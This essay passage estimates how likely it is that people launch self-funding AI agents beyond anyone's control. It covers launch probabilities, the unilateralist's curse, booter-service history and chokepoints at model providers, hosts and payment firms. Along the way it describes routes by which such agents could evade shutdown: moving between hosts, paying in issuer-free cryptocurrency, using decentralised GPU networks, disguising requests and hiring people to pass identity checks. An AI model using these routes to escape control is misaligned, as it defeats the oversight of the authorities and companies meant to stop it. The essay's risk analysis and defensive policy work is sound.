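### The chance that at least one person acts

For some risks, the number of launches matters less than whether there are any. Suppose N people are capable of launching an agent beyond their control, and each has a chance q of doing so within a year. One person holds back with probability 1 − q. If they decide independently, all N hold back with probability (1 − q)^N. So the chance that at least one of them acts is

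1 − (1 − q)^N

The product N × q is the average number of people who act. When it is well below one, it is also about equal to the chance that anyone acts. When it is well above one, somebody almost certainly acts.

| Capable people (N) | q = one in a million | q = one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |
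| 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A skill barrier reduces N, the number of people capable of running an agent. If q, the chance that any one of them launches one, is one in a million, cutting N from a million to 10,000 reduces the chance of a launch from 63 percent to 1 percent. If q is one in 10,000, the same cut reduces it from near certainty to 63 percent, and a cut from 10 million to a million changes almost nothing. A skill barrier therefore lowers the chance of a launch substantially only if it leaves N times q not far above one.

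By the central guesses above, people would launch an average of 1,000 agents a year if rung 2 is enough and 75 if rung 4 is needed, so somebody would launch one either way. Projects such as Automaton suggest that people are already trying.

Agents that last a year are rarer, so skill could matter more. With averages of 10 and 0.75 lasting agents, the chance of at least one is over 99.9 percent if rung 2 is enough and about 53 percent if rung 4 is needed. If agents were ten times as likely to last, both figures would be over 99.9 percent and the skill barrier would make almost no difference. If they were ten times less likely to last, the figures would be 63 percent and 7 percent, and the barrier would matter more.

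A barrier reduces the number of agents even when it can't prevent the first one. Ten lasting agents could do more harm than one and would take more work to find. A barrier can also delay a launch. If N times q is 0.1 a year, the average wait for a launch is ten years, but packages and better models would keep raising N during that time.

### Crazes, and skilled people with a motive

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they often copy one another, as they did in China's OpenClaw craze.

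If a million capable people act independently and q averages one in a million, the chance of at least one launch in any given year is 63 percent. If instead q is zero in nine years out of ten and a craze raises it to one in 100,000 in the tenth, the average is the same, but the chance of a launch in a year picked at random falls to about 10 percent. The craze year would bring about ten launches.

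So the formula overstates the chance that at least one person acts when people's decisions are correlated, and it doesn't show that several may act in the same month. That could be harder to deal with than the same number of launches spread over time, because hosting companies and the police would face all the agents at once. A successful launch might also lead many others to copy it, particularly if the operator published the code.

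The estimate also assumes that skilled people are no more likely than others to want such an agent. That may well be wrong, since people who build software, like Automaton's Sigil Wen, are more likely to find an independent agent interesting.

People on rung 4 are only 7.5 percent of those with the skill and money to run an agent. If they were ten times as likely as the others to want to run one, they would make up about 45 percent of the estimate's 1,000 launchers, and requiring rung 4 would remove about half the launchers instead of more than nine-tenths. If they were a hundred times as likely, it would remove about one in nine.

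Skilled people could also be less motivated to run an agent, because they usually have well-paid work and more to lose from prosecution, and they may understand the dangers better. But a lack of skill is more likely to delay strongly motivated people than to stop them. Someone on rung 2 who badly wants an independent agent can spend a year learning, hire a programmer, or find a partner online.

### The unilateralist's curse

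Some people who launch such agents will mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why this can still go badly. They consider a group whose members share the same good aims and can each take an action that affects everybody. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

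Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, one person is enough to make the action happen, and that will be the person with the most optimistic estimate. The larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

Let V be the true value of the action and F(−V) the chance that one person's error is too small to make the action look good. Then the chance that at least one of N people acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. This is the earlier formula, with q as the chance that a well-meaning person misjudges the action.

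Suppose an action is harmful, and people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve. If the harm is twice the typical size of an error (two standard deviations), one person has a 2.3 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person thinks so is 21 percent with ten people and 90 percent with a hundred, even though nearly all of them judge correctly.

The curse fits the dispute over Automaton quite well. Vitalik Buterin objected publicly but could not stop Wen, who disagreed. It would also apply to people who want to release swarms of agents because they think computation can't be unsafe, unless they are right. In that case, a larger group only makes it more likely that somebody will do something good or harmless.

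Better information won't change the minds of malicious operators, because someone who wants an agent to do harm hasn't misjudged its value to others. The ordinary formula still applies to them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent, for instance by discussing the decision with others or acting only if most would. This doesn't stop people who ignore the advice, and even those who want to follow it often can't, because they don't know who else has considered the same action and decided against it. A developer with a clever idea for an independent agent may think nobody else has had it, when many others have had it and kept quiet.

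### What limited attack-for-hire services

"Booters", an older kind of online business, offer evidence on what happens when a service removes the need for skill. These websites knock a target, often an opponent in a video game, offline for a fee. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) is a study of booters based on eleven interviews with people who ran them and a large archive of posts from underground forums.

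Booter customers needed no technical skill, but somebody had to run the service behind the website. The largest booters used dozens of servers, and their staff had to rent and configure them, replace them whenever a hosting company shut them down, and answer customers' complaints. Few competent people were willing to do this work, and when those people left, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and its customers.

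They left mainly because the work was dull. One operator told Collier and colleagues that setting up a booter was the easy part, and that he lost all motivation after almost a year. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the research, *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, says people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the courts.

Far more people therefore had the skill to run a booter than kept one running. The same is probably true of self-funding agents that still need their operators. An owner who has to reconnect accounts and answer complaints every week for a few dollars' profit may get bored and switch the agent off.

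But boredom may limit agents less than it limited booters. Collier and colleagues found that booter operators generally didn't automate the dull work because many of them lacked the skill. An AI model can write the scripts or do the work itself, and it doesn't quit from boredom. An operator who has walked away from an agent has no upkeep to get bored with, but the agent then lasts only if it can do its own repairs.

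Small booters often resold the capacity of larger ones, and one operator said 70 percent of his capacity came from other sites. The market was therefore less diverse than it looked, and losing one large supplier could disable many services at once. Agents that use the same model provider have a similar weakness.

### Whether anyone can run one yet

The estimate counts people who might succeed within a year, but perhaps nobody can yet run an agent that is truly beyond control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the June 2026 review from the multi-university research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), supports this more sceptical view, even for agents that hold their own money.

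The review distinguishes *intelligence autonomy*, the ability to act on what one perceives and learns, from *execution autonomy*, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's agents have plenty of intelligence autonomy, but a wallet provides neither kind. On this view, even if 100 million people had OpenClaw and a wallet, the owner of the server each agent ran on could still switch it off.

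The IC3 review also says that agents can't yet copy themselves to outside servers from start to finish, partly because they struggle with identity checks. If that is right, the last step of the estimate should be close to zero for agents whose operators have left, and the number of people with the skill to start one would make no difference.

This is a good objection to claims about unstoppable agents, but its evidence on copying comes from the original RepliBench tests, and later scores are much higher. The tests are simplified, so even with the higher scores it may still be true that no agent can do the whole job. But an agent doesn't have to be unstoppable to last a year on an ordinary server.

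The review also describes "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" as a possible future threat, and raises the question of how anyone could detect and stop them on decentralised networks, where no single party can intervene.

### Watching services instead of operators

If hundreds of thousands of people run agents, and perhaps a hundred million could, no authority can check them all. But their agents rely on a much smaller number of model providers, hosting companies and payment firms. These companies can act against an agent without knowing who runs it or how skilled that person is.

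How well this works depends on how many other companies an agent can try after one refuses it. Suppose each company independently has a 5 percent chance of accepting an agent that it should reject. The chance that at least one accepts the agent is 14 percent if it can try three companies and 92 percent if it can try fifty. This is the same at-least-one formula as before, except that the outcome depends on the most permissive company instead of the most optimistic person.

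Few companies sell the very best models, so their refusal to serve an agent would greatly limit its access to those models. Refusal would be less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which many companies host and some people run at home. *Personality Self-Replicators* also warns that an agent can disguise its requests as harmless.

Many companies already offer hosting, and new kinds of host are appearing. The IC3 review describes networks through which people rent out their own GPUs, sometimes for much less than a cloud company charges. These networks are poorly suited to training large models, but smaller jobs, such as running a model, are likely to be cheaper there.

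Payments are more concentrated. A handful of companies issue most stablecoins, which are dollar-linked currencies such as USDC. According to the IC3 review, the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. An agent can switch to a currency without an issuer, such as Bitcoin, but Bitcoin's price is much less stable, which makes it harder to budget for server rent.

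American financial rules mostly apply where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency might never make such an exchange. The rules also depend on identifying an operator, and the IC3 review raises the question of who that would be if an agent funds and runs services itself. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could treat an agent as a legal person for limited purposes, such as freezing its funds or requiring it to carry insurance. Their proposal would also keep the people who enable or profit from the agent liable, since otherwise a developer could use its legal status to escape responsibility.

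Hosting companies would also have to identify which agents are beyond anyone's control. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that they look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, but ordinary agents make such calls too. Suppose a million agents run on rented servers and 100 of them are beyond anyone's control. A test that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 10,090 agents, of which only 90 would be real cases. A company that shut down every agent it flagged would lose many honest customers.

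Acting early should help, because a few agents are easier to remove than thousands. Emotet, a family of malicious software, shows how hard late removal can be. In 2021 authorities from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

Collier and colleagues thought repeated takedowns of booters were worthwhile even when the sites came back, because each one gave the staff more tedious work and encouraged them to quit. An AI agent won't quit, though moving after each takedown still costs it money. Checks that require a person might work better. Qu and colleagues mention human verification as one way to hinder fully automated customers. An honest operator could pass a yearly identity check in a few minutes. An agent whose operator has left would have to find someone to pass it for the agent, and platforms such as RentAHuman already let agents hire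 people.
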